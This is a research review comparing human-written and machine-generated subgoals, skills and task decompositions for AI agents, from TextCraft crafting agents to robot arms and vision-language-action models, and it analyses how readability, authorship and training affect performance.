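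The researchers' view has some merit, because the hand-engineered subgoals are easy to trace back to their source. Each one is a snapshot of an actual game, so a person with the demonstration can see exactly when the player reached it. The model-generated subgoals are calculated from recipes, and the player may never have had exactly those quantities. But being easy to trace does not make the hand-engineered subgoals easy to understand as instructions.

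GPT-5 produced another decomposition when the researchers asked it for a completion test. It divided the trapdoor task into only two subgoals, six planks and then one trapdoor, and added a sentence explaining the steps. This version is arguably clearer than either of the lists above. The readability of model-generated subgoals evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The two sets of subgoals also differ in ways unrelated to readability. A hand-engineered subgoal covers the whole inventory, whereas each model-generated subgoal in the researchers' side-by-side examples names a single item. A test for one item doesn't check whether the agent still has what it gathered earlier, so the worker could use up the string it needs for the crossbow while getting four sticks and still pass the test for sticks. The model's list also gives raw materials their own subgoals, while the hand-engineered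 rule marks only crafted items. Either difference could produce a gap of two points or hide a larger one.

### Quantities and vagueness

Lu and colleagues say that explainability decreases step by step from hand-engineered subgoals to no subgoals, but these steps also change other things.

Without quantities, the subgoal "six birch planks" becomes "birch planks", which is just as easy to read but contains less information. The completion test also now passes as soon as the worker has one of each listed item. The first log gives the worker four planks, so the test passes. The manager can then set a trapdoor as the next subgoal while the worker is still two planks short. A drop in performance could come from the missing information or the early handover, neither of which makes the subgoal harder to read.

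The agent without subgoals doesn't fit on a scale of readability, because its only target is the final item, and anyone can understand "birch trapdoor". The amount of guidance the agent gets about what to do next declines along the series. This is a useful finding about subgoals, but it doesn't show how an agent would perform if it got the same guidance in a form people couldn't read.

### Changing the item names

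In one variant, the researchers replaced a share of the item names in the model-generated subgoals with the names of other items, using the same replacements throughout training and testing. If "birch planks" became "poppy", for example, the manager would learn to set six poppies as a subgoal when it needed six birch planks to make a trapdoor.

With a quarter of the names changed, the worker completed 29% of its subgoals and the agent finished 9% of its tasks. With all of them changed, the figures were 5% and 2%. The agent without subgoals finished 28% of its tasks. Wrong subgoals were worse than none because the worker spent its limited steps on things the task didn't need.

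The experiment removed the subgoals' grounding in the game but kept them in plain English. Anyone could understand a request for six poppies and see that it wouldn't help the agent make a trapdoor. This shows that a clearly worded subgoal can still be useless to the agent.

Because the replacements never changed, a worker could in principle have learned them as a code in which "poppy" means planks. The completion test prevented this because it still required actual poppies, so a worker that made planks in response to "poppy" would have failed. By contrast, experiments that train language models on reasoning traces swapped between problems have no check on whether the model carries out the steps in its trace.

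A test of readability would instead keep the subgoals correct but replace their item names with codes. The same codes would have to appear in the completion test, the crafting commands and the inventory. Otherwise the test would remove more than the human meaning of the names, because the worker can also use them to match subgoals to commands. For example, if a subgoal asks for "birch planks", the worker can look for the command that produces "birch planks".

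SCOPE should perform about as well in such a fully coded game. Lu and colleagues trained its small networks from scratch on text from the game, so they had not learned any English beforehand. For these networks, "birch planks" was already an arbitrary sequence of symbols, and another sequence should work about as well if it is used just as consistently. The code would also have to preserve overlaps between names, such as the shared word in "birch logs" and "birch planks". The prediction doesn't apply to agents built on large language models, which have already learned in training that planks come from logs.

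### The manager mattered more

Among the agents with correct subgoals, the manager made the largest difference. The researchers gave a worker a fixed list of hand-engineered subgoals, taken from successful demonstrations, to complete in order. It finished 24% of its tasks, compared with 58% for the agent with a tuned manager. This 34-point gap is 17 times the gap between the two sets of subgoals. The worker with the fixed list did no better than an agent with no subgoals, although the researchers had chosen the hand-engineered set for its high interpretability.

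The worker's mistakes explain much of this. It sometimes tried to collect items that it had to craft, or to craft items without the ingredients. Most errors happened when the inventory was unlike anything in training, often because the worker had failed an earlier subgoal or collected too much. A fixed list can't adapt when this happens, but a tuned manager can propose a different subgoal based on the new inventory. The manager also learned during practice to avoid subgoals that its worker tended to fail. This raises the success rate for the whole task considerably, because the chances of completing each subgoal multiply.

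Lu and colleagues label this variant "without manager RL-finetuning", but they describe an agent with no manager at all. The comparison therefore removes both a manager that can respond to the current state and that manager's RL finetuning. Testing an agent whose manager had only imitated the demonstrations would have separated the effects of these two changes.

Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. They compared two agents that wrote plans people can read. One wrote an English plan at the start and then followed it, completing 27% of TextCraft tasks. The other, ADaPT, split a step into smaller ones when that step failed, and it completed 52%. The agents used different planning prompts, so ADaPT's ability to revise its plan may not explain the whole difference.

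Tuning the manager may matter less when the worker is strong. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) also trained a two-level agent for TextCraft and other text environments, but they used reinforcement learning only for the worker. Their manager learned only by imitating example subgoals, and they report better results than earlier language-model agents. This fits another result from SCOPE, where improving the worker's success on single subgoals led to disproportionately large gains on whole tasks.

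### What a small crafting game can show

TextCraft is unusually well suited to subgoals because the recipes are on the screen, the inventory is fully visible, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Gharzeddine and Saab describe the game as a chain of mostly known prerequisites, and found that elaborate ways of moving between subtasks often just added overhead. Since the recipes largely determine what has to happen, a person and a language model will tend to find similar subgoals. We would therefore expect only a small gap between hand-written and model-generated subgoals, however much readability matters.

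The experiment also covers only a narrow range of readability. Both sets of subgoals are inventory lists with ordinary item names, unlike the latent vectors that some agents use. Lu and colleagues point out that people may not be able to write a decomposition rule for more complex environments, which would leave model-generated subgoals as the only practical option. TextCraft can't show how well an agent would do in such environments.

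SCOPE is also far from the best agent on this game. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports success rates of 83% for GPT-4o, 93% for OpenAI's o3 and 91% for a 7-billion-parameter model that its researchers trained by reinforcement learning. These agents act turn by turn without a separate manager, though they may plan in their reasoning text. The test set includes the easiest tasks, those of depth 1, so the scores aren't directly comparable with SCOPE's. Still, GPT-4o solved 64% of the depth-3 tasks. Explicit subgoals doubled the success rate of a small network, but a more capable model may gain less from them.

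The finding also rests on a single study. In January 2026, the public record of the preprint by Lu and colleagues listed only the original version of 10 December 2025, and no replication appears to have followed. In later work on the game, Park and Kwon examine performance, the amount of text their agent uses and the contribution of each component, but not whether people can read the subgoals. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) introduces a harder version called TextCraft-Synth, with recipe trees up to nine levels deep. TextCraft-Synth would be a better setting for repeating the comparison, because small differences in how reliably the worker completes each subgoal would compound over a longer chain into a larger difference in success.

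## Other comparisons of human-written and machine-made decompositions

Other researchers have compared human-written and machine-made decompositions on tasks that leave more choice than TextCraft, such as planning a trip, crossing a maze or picking up a cup with a robot arm. The results differ widely. In one comparison, agents with human-written instructions scored more than 40 percentage points higher than agents with machine-written ones. In another, an agent learned twice as fast with subgoals it had found itself.

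### Task networks for language-model agents

Hsiao and colleagues tested whether a written plan helps language models with tasks that take many small actions. Their plans were hierarchical task networks, which are sets of rules, called methods, that each split a named task into an ordered list of smaller ones. In the travel network, "process user request" splits into taking notes on the request, choosing a departing flight, choosing a returning flight and choosing accommodation. The agent directly carries out any task that no method splits.

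Each task also has an effect, a sentence that should be true when the agent has finished. For the departing flight, the notes should contain a flight number and a cost that fit the request. The researchers' system, ProcLLM, takes the agent through the network in a loop:

1. The system shows the agent its current task, the effect and the agent's own notes.
2. The agent reads a file, writes to a file or asks for verification. On some problems it can also write Python code, which the system runs.
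3. When the agent asks for verification, a language model checks the relevant files against the effect.
4. If the effect holds, the system moves on to the next task. Otherwise the agent receives feedback and continues.

The agent has 100 rounds to finish. It sees the output of only its latest action, so it has to write down anything it will need later.

The researchers compared three conditions: a network written by people, a network written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no network. Without a network, the agent had a single task that described the finished result. The researchers tried Gemini's networks on only two of their four problems, so the travel and recipe results are only for a human-written network and no network.

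In the travel problem, the agent had to book two flights and a hotel for each of 43 requests. Each column below gives the share of requests for which it got everything right up to that point.

| | Departing flight | Returning flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70b, no network | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70b, human network | 54% | 42% | 12% |
| GPT-oss 120b, no network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss 120b, human network | 81% | 61% | 40% |

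With the network, GPT-oss 120b chose the right departing flight 81% of the time. When it did, it got the returning flight right 74% of the time, and when both flights were right, it got the hotel right 65% of the time. No single step was very unreliable, but the agent failed most requests because these probabilities multiply.

In the recipe problem, the agent received a list of ingredients and had to name a dish it could make from them, using two look-up functions. The human network raised the success rate of GPT-oss 120b from 0% to 25%, and that of a Nemotron model tuned for coding from 50% to 80%. There were only 20 problems, so these figures are rough.

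The third problem was Blocks World, where the agent plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks into a required tower. At the hardest setting, with nine blocks, GPT-oss 120b succeeded about 70% of the time with the human network and less than 5% of the time without one. The much smaller GPT-oss 20b with the human network clearly outperformed the 120b model without one.

Part of this gain comes from note-taking, which has little to do with dividing up the puzzle. Without a network, GPT-oss 120b often read the request, then the problem specification, then the request again, and ran out of rounds without taking notes. Hsiao and colleagues say they could reduce this problem in Blocks World by adding "have notes on the request and problem specification" to the final goal. But note-taking can't explain the whole gain, because Nemotron takes notes without being told to and still did much better with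 a network on the travel and recipe problems.

### How Gemini's networks differed from the human ones

Gemini's networks worked better than no network. Their results compared with the human-written networks were mixed, but Hsiao and colleagues conclude that they helped less overall, and think model-written networks generally lack the "specificity" of human ones. Both kinds consist of short English instructions in the same format, so readability doesn't explain the difference.

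The networks in Hsiao and colleagues' paper support this explanation for one problem but not the other. In Unit Movement, the agent must move units across a map to surround a target. One example has 45 units, and at least nine of them must reach each of three places next to the target. With the human-written network, the agent sorts the units into three groups, chooses a strategy for each group, and then writes the moves for one group at a time. Gemini's network has a step called "plan strategy" and another called "write actions to notes", so the agent has to write all 45 moves in one step.

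In Blocks World, Gemini's network is more detailed. It has separate steps for clearing misplaced blocks, building the required stacks and writing out the answer. The human network's instructions are to take notes and "unstack all blocks", with no separate step for building the tower. But unstacking everything may be easier than clearing only the misplaced blocks, because the agent doesn't have to work out which blocks are misplaced. How much reasoning a step requires may matter more than how specific its wording is, although the researchers didn't test this.

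Some of Gemini's steps also had completion tests that couldn't detect failure. In Unit Movement, one step is complete when the agent has read the request. The verifier receives only the request file, which looks the same whether or not the agent has read it.

Gemini did not work independently of people either. Its prompt explained that the agent needs to take frequent notes, and one of the two example tasks was about taking notes, so people had already given Gemini the remedy for the reading loop. The researchers also used only one human-written network and one Gemini network per problem, and another person's network or a second attempt by Gemini might have changed the ranking.

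### Written skills

Several larger studies compare human-written and machine-written "skills", which are instructions an agent can consult while it works on a certain kind of task. Skills are only a rough substitute for subgoals, because they can include facts and advice as well as steps, and nothing checks that the agent completes each step. The comparison does keep readability fairly constant, since both kinds of skill are ordinary text.

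*SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents given no skills, skills curated by people, or skills that an agent wrote in a separate session before a fresh agent attempted the task. Compared with no skills, across three combinations of model and software, the curated skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the agent-written skills lowered it by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives earlier figures from the same benchmark, with a gain of 16 points for curated skills and a loss of 1 point for agent-written ones. How much harm agent-written skills do is therefore unclear, but curated skills did much better in both sets of figures.

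In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), all four methods of generating skills beat having none, but in one set of results agents scored 74.5% with human-written skills and 31.1% with skills from Self Feedback, the method that did best on average. The generated skills often left out essential content, and agents ignored some of them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates and manages its own skills, which also helped, but less than human-written ones. The paper points out that the tasks in SkillLearnBench were chosen because they depend on skills, which gives an advantage to an author who already knows what the agent is missing.

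Machine-written skills help less when they are general. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports tests of nine model configurations on 56 data-science tasks. Skills that a language model wrote for whole families of tasks did not significantly improve performance, and a control text of the same length did about as well. On tasks where the agents already did well, the skills were mostly redundant.

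One experiment comes closer to changing only the form of the instructions. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested a small model three times on each of 40 tasks. The model succeeded 26.7% of the time without a skill, 42.5% with the original curated skill, 37.5% with a plain-text rewrite and 29.2% with a structured rewrite. A larger model also did worse with the structured version, at 55.8% compared with 64.2%. People can read all of these versions, so the drop probably reflects lost detail or a format that suited the models less well. The size of the drop is uncertain because the small model's 95% intervals overlap (31% to 54% for the original, 18% to 42% for the structured rewrite).

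### Photographs and latent subgoals for a robot arm

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares subgoals that people can see with subgoals that exist only as vectors. The researchers gave a robot arm a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new position. An encoder turned this picture and the current camera image into latent vectors, z_goal and z. The planner then searched for the actions a₁, …, a_h that minimise

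‖F(a₁, …, a_h; z) − z_goal‖₁

where F is a learned world model that predicts the latent vector after those actions. In other words, the planner looks for actions that should make the scene resemble the picture as closely as possible.

A planner can choose each movement by how much closer it brings the scene to the goal. This works when every useful movement brings the scene closer, but to move a cup, the arm may first have to move away from its final position to reach the cup. A flat planner, which uses no subgoals, chose its movements greedily and never succeeded.

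The researchers then manually prepared a picture of the arm at the grasping point for each starting arrangement. The flat planner used this picture as its first goal and the final picture as its second. In the hierarchical version, a second world model, which predicts over longer periods, produced latent subgoals without human help. The researchers also tested Octo, a robot policy that accepts goal images, with the manually prepared pictures.

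| Planner | Subgoals | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | Latent, generated by the model | 70% | 60% |
| Flat | Manual pictures | 80% | 80% |
| Hierarchical | Manual pictures | 80% | 80% |
| Octo | Manual pictures | 20% | 10% |

The latent subgoals achieved most of what the manual ones did. The remaining gap is less certain than 50 trials per percentage would suggest, because the trials were five repeats of ten arrangements and the repeats mostly gave the same outcome. A ten-point gap therefore corresponds to about one arrangement. Octo's results show that a good subgoal is not enough if the worker can't carry it out.

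The subgoals in this comparison differ both in who made them and in how readable they are. But the encoder turns the manual pictures into latent vectors before the planner uses them, so the planner works with vectors in both cases and can't benefit directly from a person's ability to understand the pictures. The person contributed the knowledge that the arm has to reach the grasping point first.

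The latent subgoals can also be turned back into pictures for people to inspect. The researchers varied how many numbers the high-level planner used to describe each stretch of movement, and performance was best with four. Using more numbers made the pictures sharper but the subgoals harder for the lower level to reach.

In the same study, a hand-designed description of movement did worse than a learned one. The hand-designed description was the gripper's net displacement over each stretch, which is easy to understand. Plans based on the learned description were closer to an expert's, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.80. Net displacement leaves out detours, so an arm that moves down and then across gets the same description as one that moves diagonally, even if the diagonal path is blocked.

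### Doorways and learned stopping points

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found a clear advantage for machine-made subgoals in a simulated robot that had to cross a four-room maze. The robot used option-critic, a method that learns several options and the points at which each one stops. The researchers treat these stopping points as subgoals. In a second version, they set the subgoals by hand at each doorway and at the final goal, because these divide the route evenly.

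| | Training steps until the route stopped improving | Length of final route |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals set by the agent | 163,815 | 32.4 actions |
| Subgoals set by hand | 350,398 | 43.4 actions |

Both differences were statistically significant over five runs of each version. Johnson and Weitzenfeld measured speed and route length but not success rate. They attribute the result to exploration, since an option-critic agent explores largely by trying different options and fixed subgoals limit when it can do so.

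The comparison therefore also changed how often the agent could switch options. In another experiment, Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied the penalty for ending an option. Agents whose options averaged about 9 steps needed about 240,000 training steps, and those whose options averaged about 17 needed about 422,000. Two doorways divide a 43-action route into three legs averaging about 14 actions, and agents with hand-set subgoals needed a number of training steps between those two totals. Long options may explain much of the slower learning, even if doorways are sensible subgoals.

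The fastest agents in that experiment had no penalty and needed only about 92,000 training steps. Their options lasted 1.03 steps on average, so they had almost no subgoals. But in a separate test, agents that had to choose a new option at every step learned more slowly than agents with learned stopping points.

People can easily recognize a doorway as a subgoal. The learned stopping points are harder to interpret, and some came so close together that the agent switched options at almost every step. But the agent never received a description of either kind of stopping point, so a doorway was to it only a place where an option ended.

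### When nobody supplies the subgoals

Agents don't always find useful subgoals on their own. *Does Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Outperform Standard Reinforcement Learning in Goal-Oriented Environments?* compares hierarchical and flat methods in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Without prior knowledge, predefined subgoals or carefully shaped rewards, the hierarchical methods did not outperform all of the flat ones. The researchers suggest that the hierarchical methods group actions from the bottom up, and that these groups may not match the way the task divides.

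Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, trained agents on subgoals chosen by people. In one minigame of the strategy game StarCraft II, the player has to train as many marines as possible, so the agent practised building supply depots, then barracks, then marines. Their best agent scored 6.7 on average after 3.4 million training samples. Earlier flat agents had scored 3 after 600 million samples and 123 after 10 billion. The human subgoals greatly reduced the early training needed, but the amounts of training differ too much to tell which approach would eventually do better. In a second minigame, which rewards skilful resource gathering, their agent scored far below both flat agents.

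The subgoals also helped the researchers diagnose their worst agent, which scored only 0.1. Its separate learning curves showed that it had never properly learned to build barracks. The study didn't include machine-made subgoals, so it doesn't show whether those would have saved as much practice.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can supply subgoals to an agent that learns by trial and error. *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser, 2025) tested three language models in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. The language model received a description of the whole map and listed subgoals such as picking up a key and unlocking a door, while the agent saw only a small area around itself. The agent earned an extra reward for reaching each subgoal, and the reward was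 larger if it got there sooner.

Calling a language model in every training episode would have been too slow, so the researchers measured how often each model's subgoals differed from the correct sequence and introduced errors at the same rate during training. More accurate subgoals usually led to faster learning. But in one large map, agents learned best with DeepSeek's subgoals, which were right only 76% of the time, compared with 93% for Llama's and 96% for Qwen's. The researchers think DeepSeek's wrong subgoals helped because they were often closer to the agent and so easier to reach early in training.

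They also presented the subgoals in three forms: as coordinates, as a code for the target object, and as a sentence that a language encoder turned into a vector. In the large map, agents given coordinates needed 40% fewer training samples than those given sentences and 7% fewer than those given object codes. Where targets were usually near or within view, the other two forms worked better than coordinates. An agent can act on "the red key" if it can see the key, but coordinates give a direction even when the key is out of sight. The best form depended on what the agent could observe. Sentences, the easiest form for people to read, had no consistent advantage.

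Language models can also write reward machines. A reward machine is a diagram of states that tracks an agent's progress and determines when to reward it, for instance when it picks up a key and again when it opens the door. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that generate these machines from prompts or expert demonstrations, and *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to do the same. This research mostly aims to save people design work. Comparing human-written and model-written reward machines for the same task would be a good test of whether authorship affects performance, since both would use the same notation, but published comparisons are hard to find.

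### Automatically designed workflows

A workflow divides a task among several calls to language models, for example by having one call draft an answer and another check it. People designed the early workflows by hand. *AgentCo-op* (2026) traces the move to automatic design through systems such as ADAS, which searches over agents written as code, and AFlow, which repeatedly changes a workflow, runs it on sample tasks and uses the scores to decide what to try next. According to *EvoMAS* (2026), studies of such methods show that automatically designed agents can beat hand-crafted ones on a range of tasks. People can read both hand-designed and automatically designed workflows, at least if they can read code.

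It is less clear that the search finds better ways to divide the work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a single agent matched the performance of workflows that AFlow had optimised, so part of the advantage over hand-crafted designs may come from better prompts or extra computation.

Other tasks seem to benefit from a workflow. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) used AFlow to generate 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle. On a navigation puzzle, workflows built from small models averaged 89%, while a single attempt by the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 10%. On magic squares, the figures were 36% and 3%. The comparison doesn't include human-designed workflows, and a workflow can make many model calls, while the baseline makes only one.

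Newer systems also train the models inside the workflow. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that earlier methods were limited because the models that solved the subtasks stayed fixed. *AgentFactory* (2026) reports that optimising models and workflows together beat existing methods by an average of 9.1% on eight benchmarks. Such gains are weaker evidence about whether humans or machines should write the decomposition, because the models that solve the subtasks improve too.

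### When each side wins

The table includes the TextCraft comparison by Lu and colleagues. "Both" in the fourth column means that people can read both the human-written and the machine-made decompositions.

| Study | Human version | Machine version | Readable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Inventory lists from a rule | Inventory lists from GPT-5's program | Both | Human 58%, machine 56%; could be chance |
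| Hsiao and colleagues | Task networks | Networks by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | Mixed; human better overall |
| *SkillsBench* | Curated skills | Agent-written skills | Both | Human better; machine worse than no skills |
| *SkillLearnBench* | Human-written skills | Generated skills | Both | Human 74.5%, machine 31.1% in one set of results |
| *MUSE-Autoskill* | Human-written skills | Self-created skills | Both | Human better |
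| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Pictures of the grasping point | Latent vectors | Human only | Human 80% and 80%, machine 70% and 60% |
| Johnson and Weitzenfeld | Doorways | Learned stopping points | Mainly human | Machine learned twice as fast |
| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues | Correct sequence, used as the standard | Language-model subgoals | Both | Accuracy usually helped, with an exception |
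| Studies cited in *EvoMAS* | Hand-crafted agents | Automatically designed agents | Both | Machine better on a range of tasks |
| Xu and colleagues | Ordered subtasks | None tested | Human | Far fewer samples, but lower scores than the best flat agent |
| 2D Minecraft study | None supplied | Automatically learned hierarchy | Not assessed | No better than the best flat methods |

People did best when they knew something that the agent needed and was unlikely to discover. The robot researchers knew where the arm had to grasp the cup, and the curated skills included content that the generated ones often lacked. When the task largely determines the steps, as in TextCraft, this knowledge gives a person little advantage.

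Machines did best when they could try a decomposition, measure the result and change it. Option-critic adjusts its stopping points throughout training, and AFlow scores its workflows on sample tasks, but Gemini wrote its task networks from a description of the problem. The machines' advantage comes as much from testing as from who wrote the decomposition, and a person who could measure hundreds of versions might benefit in the same way. Testing can't supply every kind of missing knowledge, which may be why the generated skills in SkillLearnBench remained so far behind the human-written ones.

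Readability explains few of these results. Where people can read both the human-written and machine-made subgoals, the performance gap still ranges from two points to more than forty, and either set can perform better. In the two studies where the human-written subgoals were clearly easier to read, they did better in one and worse in the other. Neither agent could have used that readability, because the robot's planner received every subgoal as a vector and the maze agent received no description of the subgoals.

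## Robot experiments with subgoals in words, as vectors, or left out

Most of the comparisons discussed so far changed who wrote the subgoals, how detailed they were or what form they took. Experiments with vision-language-action models, which control robots and vehicles, can be better controlled because researchers can train two models on the same readable subtasks and vary only whether the actions depend on them. In the best-controlled study of this kind, robots did about as well on average when their actions didn't depend on the current plan as when they did.

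### Three ways to use a written subtask

Suppose a robot has to put the dishes in the sink, and its model writes "pick up the plate" before the robot moves. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, distinguish three ways in which a model can use this text:

- As a training target. The model learns to write the subtask from what the cameras show. This changes its internal representation of the scene, which it also uses to choose actions.
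- As memory. The model adds the subtask to a record that it reads later. If the robot has pressed a button twice, the current camera image may not show this, but the record can.
- As an input to the current action. The model finishes writing and then chooses a movement based on the text as well as the images.

Text delays the robot only when it is used as an input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the robot can't start moving until the model has written the last one. Lu, You and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning before acting. On two benchmarks that don't require memory, the writing took 53% to 70% of the time between seeing and acting. If the benefit of text comes mainly from training on it, the robot could avoid this delay by acting without writing first.

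### A household robot with its subtasks switched off

An early test of this idea came from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. It works in two stages, with the same network acting as both manager and worker:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ̂)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the overall command, ℓ̂ is the subtask the model writes, and a is a short sequence of movements. Given "clean the bedroom", the model might write "pick up the pillow" and then produce the movements to do it. The last term contains the subtask but not the overall command, so the command can affect the movements only through the subtask.

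People supplied subtasks for training by labelling each step in recordings of robots at work. Expert users also directed a trained robot in real time, choosing one subtask after another, which gave the model examples of instructions that its low-level policy could follow. These live instructions made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots, but the robot performed significantly worse when they were left out of training.

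The researchers then compared several ways of choosing subtasks on four chores, with ten trials per chore. They scored each trial by the share of possible points the robot earned. In the dishes chore, the robot earned one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. A robot that always moved half the dishes would score about 50% even though it never finished the task.

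The full model, which wrote its own subtasks, scored highest, above even a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best model had the same training but, when run, acted directly on the overall command without writing subtasks. A model trained without any subtask data did significantly worse. The worst results came from using GPT-4 as the manager, with a description of the task and a list of common subtasks to choose from.

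Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of subtasks comes from including them in training. The experiment may even understate this benefit, because the worker had learned to act on subtasks, and switching them off gave it a kind of instruction that was less common in its training. A worker trained from the start to act without them might have come closer to the full model. But the subtask data also included labels that taught the model to locate relevant objects in the image. The model trained without subtask data probably lost this training too, so we can't attribute its whole deficit to the missing text.

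Results also varied with who chose the subtasks, ranging from best to worst among the model, the human expert and GPT-4, even though all three used plain English. The researchers think their model beat GPT-4 because it had learned strategies that helped its worker succeed. This might also explain the model's lead over the human expert, since a person can choose a sensible subtask that the robot carries out badly. The tuned manager in the TextCraft experiment had a similar advantage to the model's.

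### One change to the attention mask

Lu, You and colleagues wanted to avoid switching text off in a model that had learned to rely on it. They also criticise earlier studies that compared robots with and without written reasoning but changed the training data or how the model produced actions at the same time. In their study, the two policies trained on reasoning differ in a single setting.

Each policy has two parts. The backbone is a vision-language model that processes images and text. The action expert is a smaller network that uses the backbone's internal representation to produce movements. An attention mask determines which parts of the input and text the action expert can use.

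A training example works as follows:

1. The backbone receives the context c, which contains the camera images, the robot's state and the instruction.
2. It learns to write the reasoning r, and then a version of the correct actions in tokens, which speeds up training.
3. The action expert learns to produce the actual movements a. It starts from random numbers and corrects them over several steps.
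4. Training reduces the errors of both parts together, by minimising L = L_action + λL_text. The weight λ determines how much the text and the action tokens count.

The researchers trained three policies in this way:

| Policy | Learns to write reasoning | Action expert can read the current reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | No | No |
| Explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Masked reasoning (TacitVLA) | Yes | No |

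The explicit and masked policies use the same examples, prompts and training procedure. If the explicit policy does better, access to the text must improve its actions. On tasks that don't need memory, if the masked policy does better than the policy without reasoning, the benefit must come from learning to write the text.

At deployment, the model writes its reasoning from the same context that the action expert receives, so the text can add computation but no new information.

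The researchers tested the policies in simulation on several benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 cases, made by changing features of the LIBERO robot tasks such as the lighting, the camera position or where the robot starts. The reasoning text there describes the scene and the next steps. In the driving test, the model steers through 441 traffic scenes, and the text briefly explains what the car should do. RMBench has nine long tasks that require memory, of which the researchers used four, and the text names the next subtask.

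| | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | Masked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, success rate | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| RMBench, success rate | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, time until action is ready | 147 ms | 497 ms | 147 ms |
| Driving, time until action is ready | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| RMBench, time until action is ready | 162–170 ms | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |

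On all three, the masked policy scored within a point of the explicit one and was about as fast as the policy without reasoning. On the standard LIBERO tasks, each policy succeeded about 98% of the time, so reasoning could not have raised the success rate much.

The LIBERO-Plus result is the most precise. If we treat the cases as independent, the standard error of a difference between two policies is about 0.6 percentage points. The gap between explicit and masked reasoning is no larger than this, while the 5.3-point gain from training on reasoning is about eight times the standard error. The driving gain is less certain because there were far fewer scenes. In both tests, the researchers trained one policy of each kind and repeated only the evaluation, so, as in the TextCraft experiment, we don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

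If anything, the success rates overstate how well explicit reasoning performs, because they don't penalise delay. The driving simulator needs a new plan every 100 ms of simulated time, but all three policies take longer than this, so it pauses until they finish. In LIBERO, the robot moves for 250 ms before it needs another decision. A real robot using the explicit policy would then have to stop for about a quarter of a second before moving again.

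### Equal averages, different mistakes

The explicit and masked policies had nearly the same overall score on LIBERO-Plus, but they coped with different changes:

| Change to the task | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | Masked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 59.7% | 71.1% | 69.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 41.0% | 51.5% | 42.2% |
| Sensor noise | 51.7% | 51.1% | 60.0% |

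When the camera moved, explicit reasoning helped by more than ten points and masked reasoning hardly helped. With noisy images, the pattern reversed. These two differences almost cancel out because each type of change has about 1,600 cases. They are too large to be chance variation between test cases, although another training run might produce a different pattern. One possible but untested explanation for the camera result is that the reasoning text gives the positions of objects, such as a pot at the front and centre, which helps an action expert that has never seen the scene from that angle.

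The driving scores also combine different kinds of error. The explicit policy drove 1.01 km per infraction, meaning a collision it caused or a departure from the road. The masked policy and the policy without reasoning both drove 0.87 km per infraction, so the masked policy was no safer by this measure, although it got through more scenes. The explicit policy's lead isn't large compared with the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that reading the text made the car safer.

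Lu, You and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough. Their average results support this, but a developer worried about a particular danger, such as a displaced camera, has reason to test both designs.

### When the text is the robot's memory

On RMBench, training on reasoning appears to add about 17 points, but almost all of this comes from one task:

| RMBench task | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | Masked reasoning |
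|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Ranking Try | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| Battery Try | 42.0% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| Cover Blocks | 97.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Press Button | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

In Press Button, the robot sees two numbers on a table. The left number is how many times it has to press the left button, and the right number is how many times it has to press the middle button. It then has to press a third button to confirm. A button looks the same after two presses as after three. The explicit and masked policies keep a written record of the subtasks they have attempted, so they can count the entries. The policy without reasoning has no such record, and the images it receives (the first of the episode, one from 32 actions earlier and the current ones) don't show how many presses came before.

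The masked policy does read the record. The mask blocks only the reasoning that the model writes for the current step, and by the next step that text has become part of the context. The model can therefore write each entry while the robot is moving. If T_action is the time needed to choose an action, T_reason the time needed to write the entry and T_exec the time the robot spends moving, then the delay before each action is

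T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

In Press Button, writing takes about 66 ms and the movement about 7 seconds, so the writing adds no delay.

This is the clearest case in the study where text affects what the robot does after training. But the policy without reasoning has no record of the count, so the comparison shows that the robot needs memory, though not that the memory has to be readable. The researchers didn't test an unreadable record, such as one that replaced each entry with a code or stored the count as a vector.

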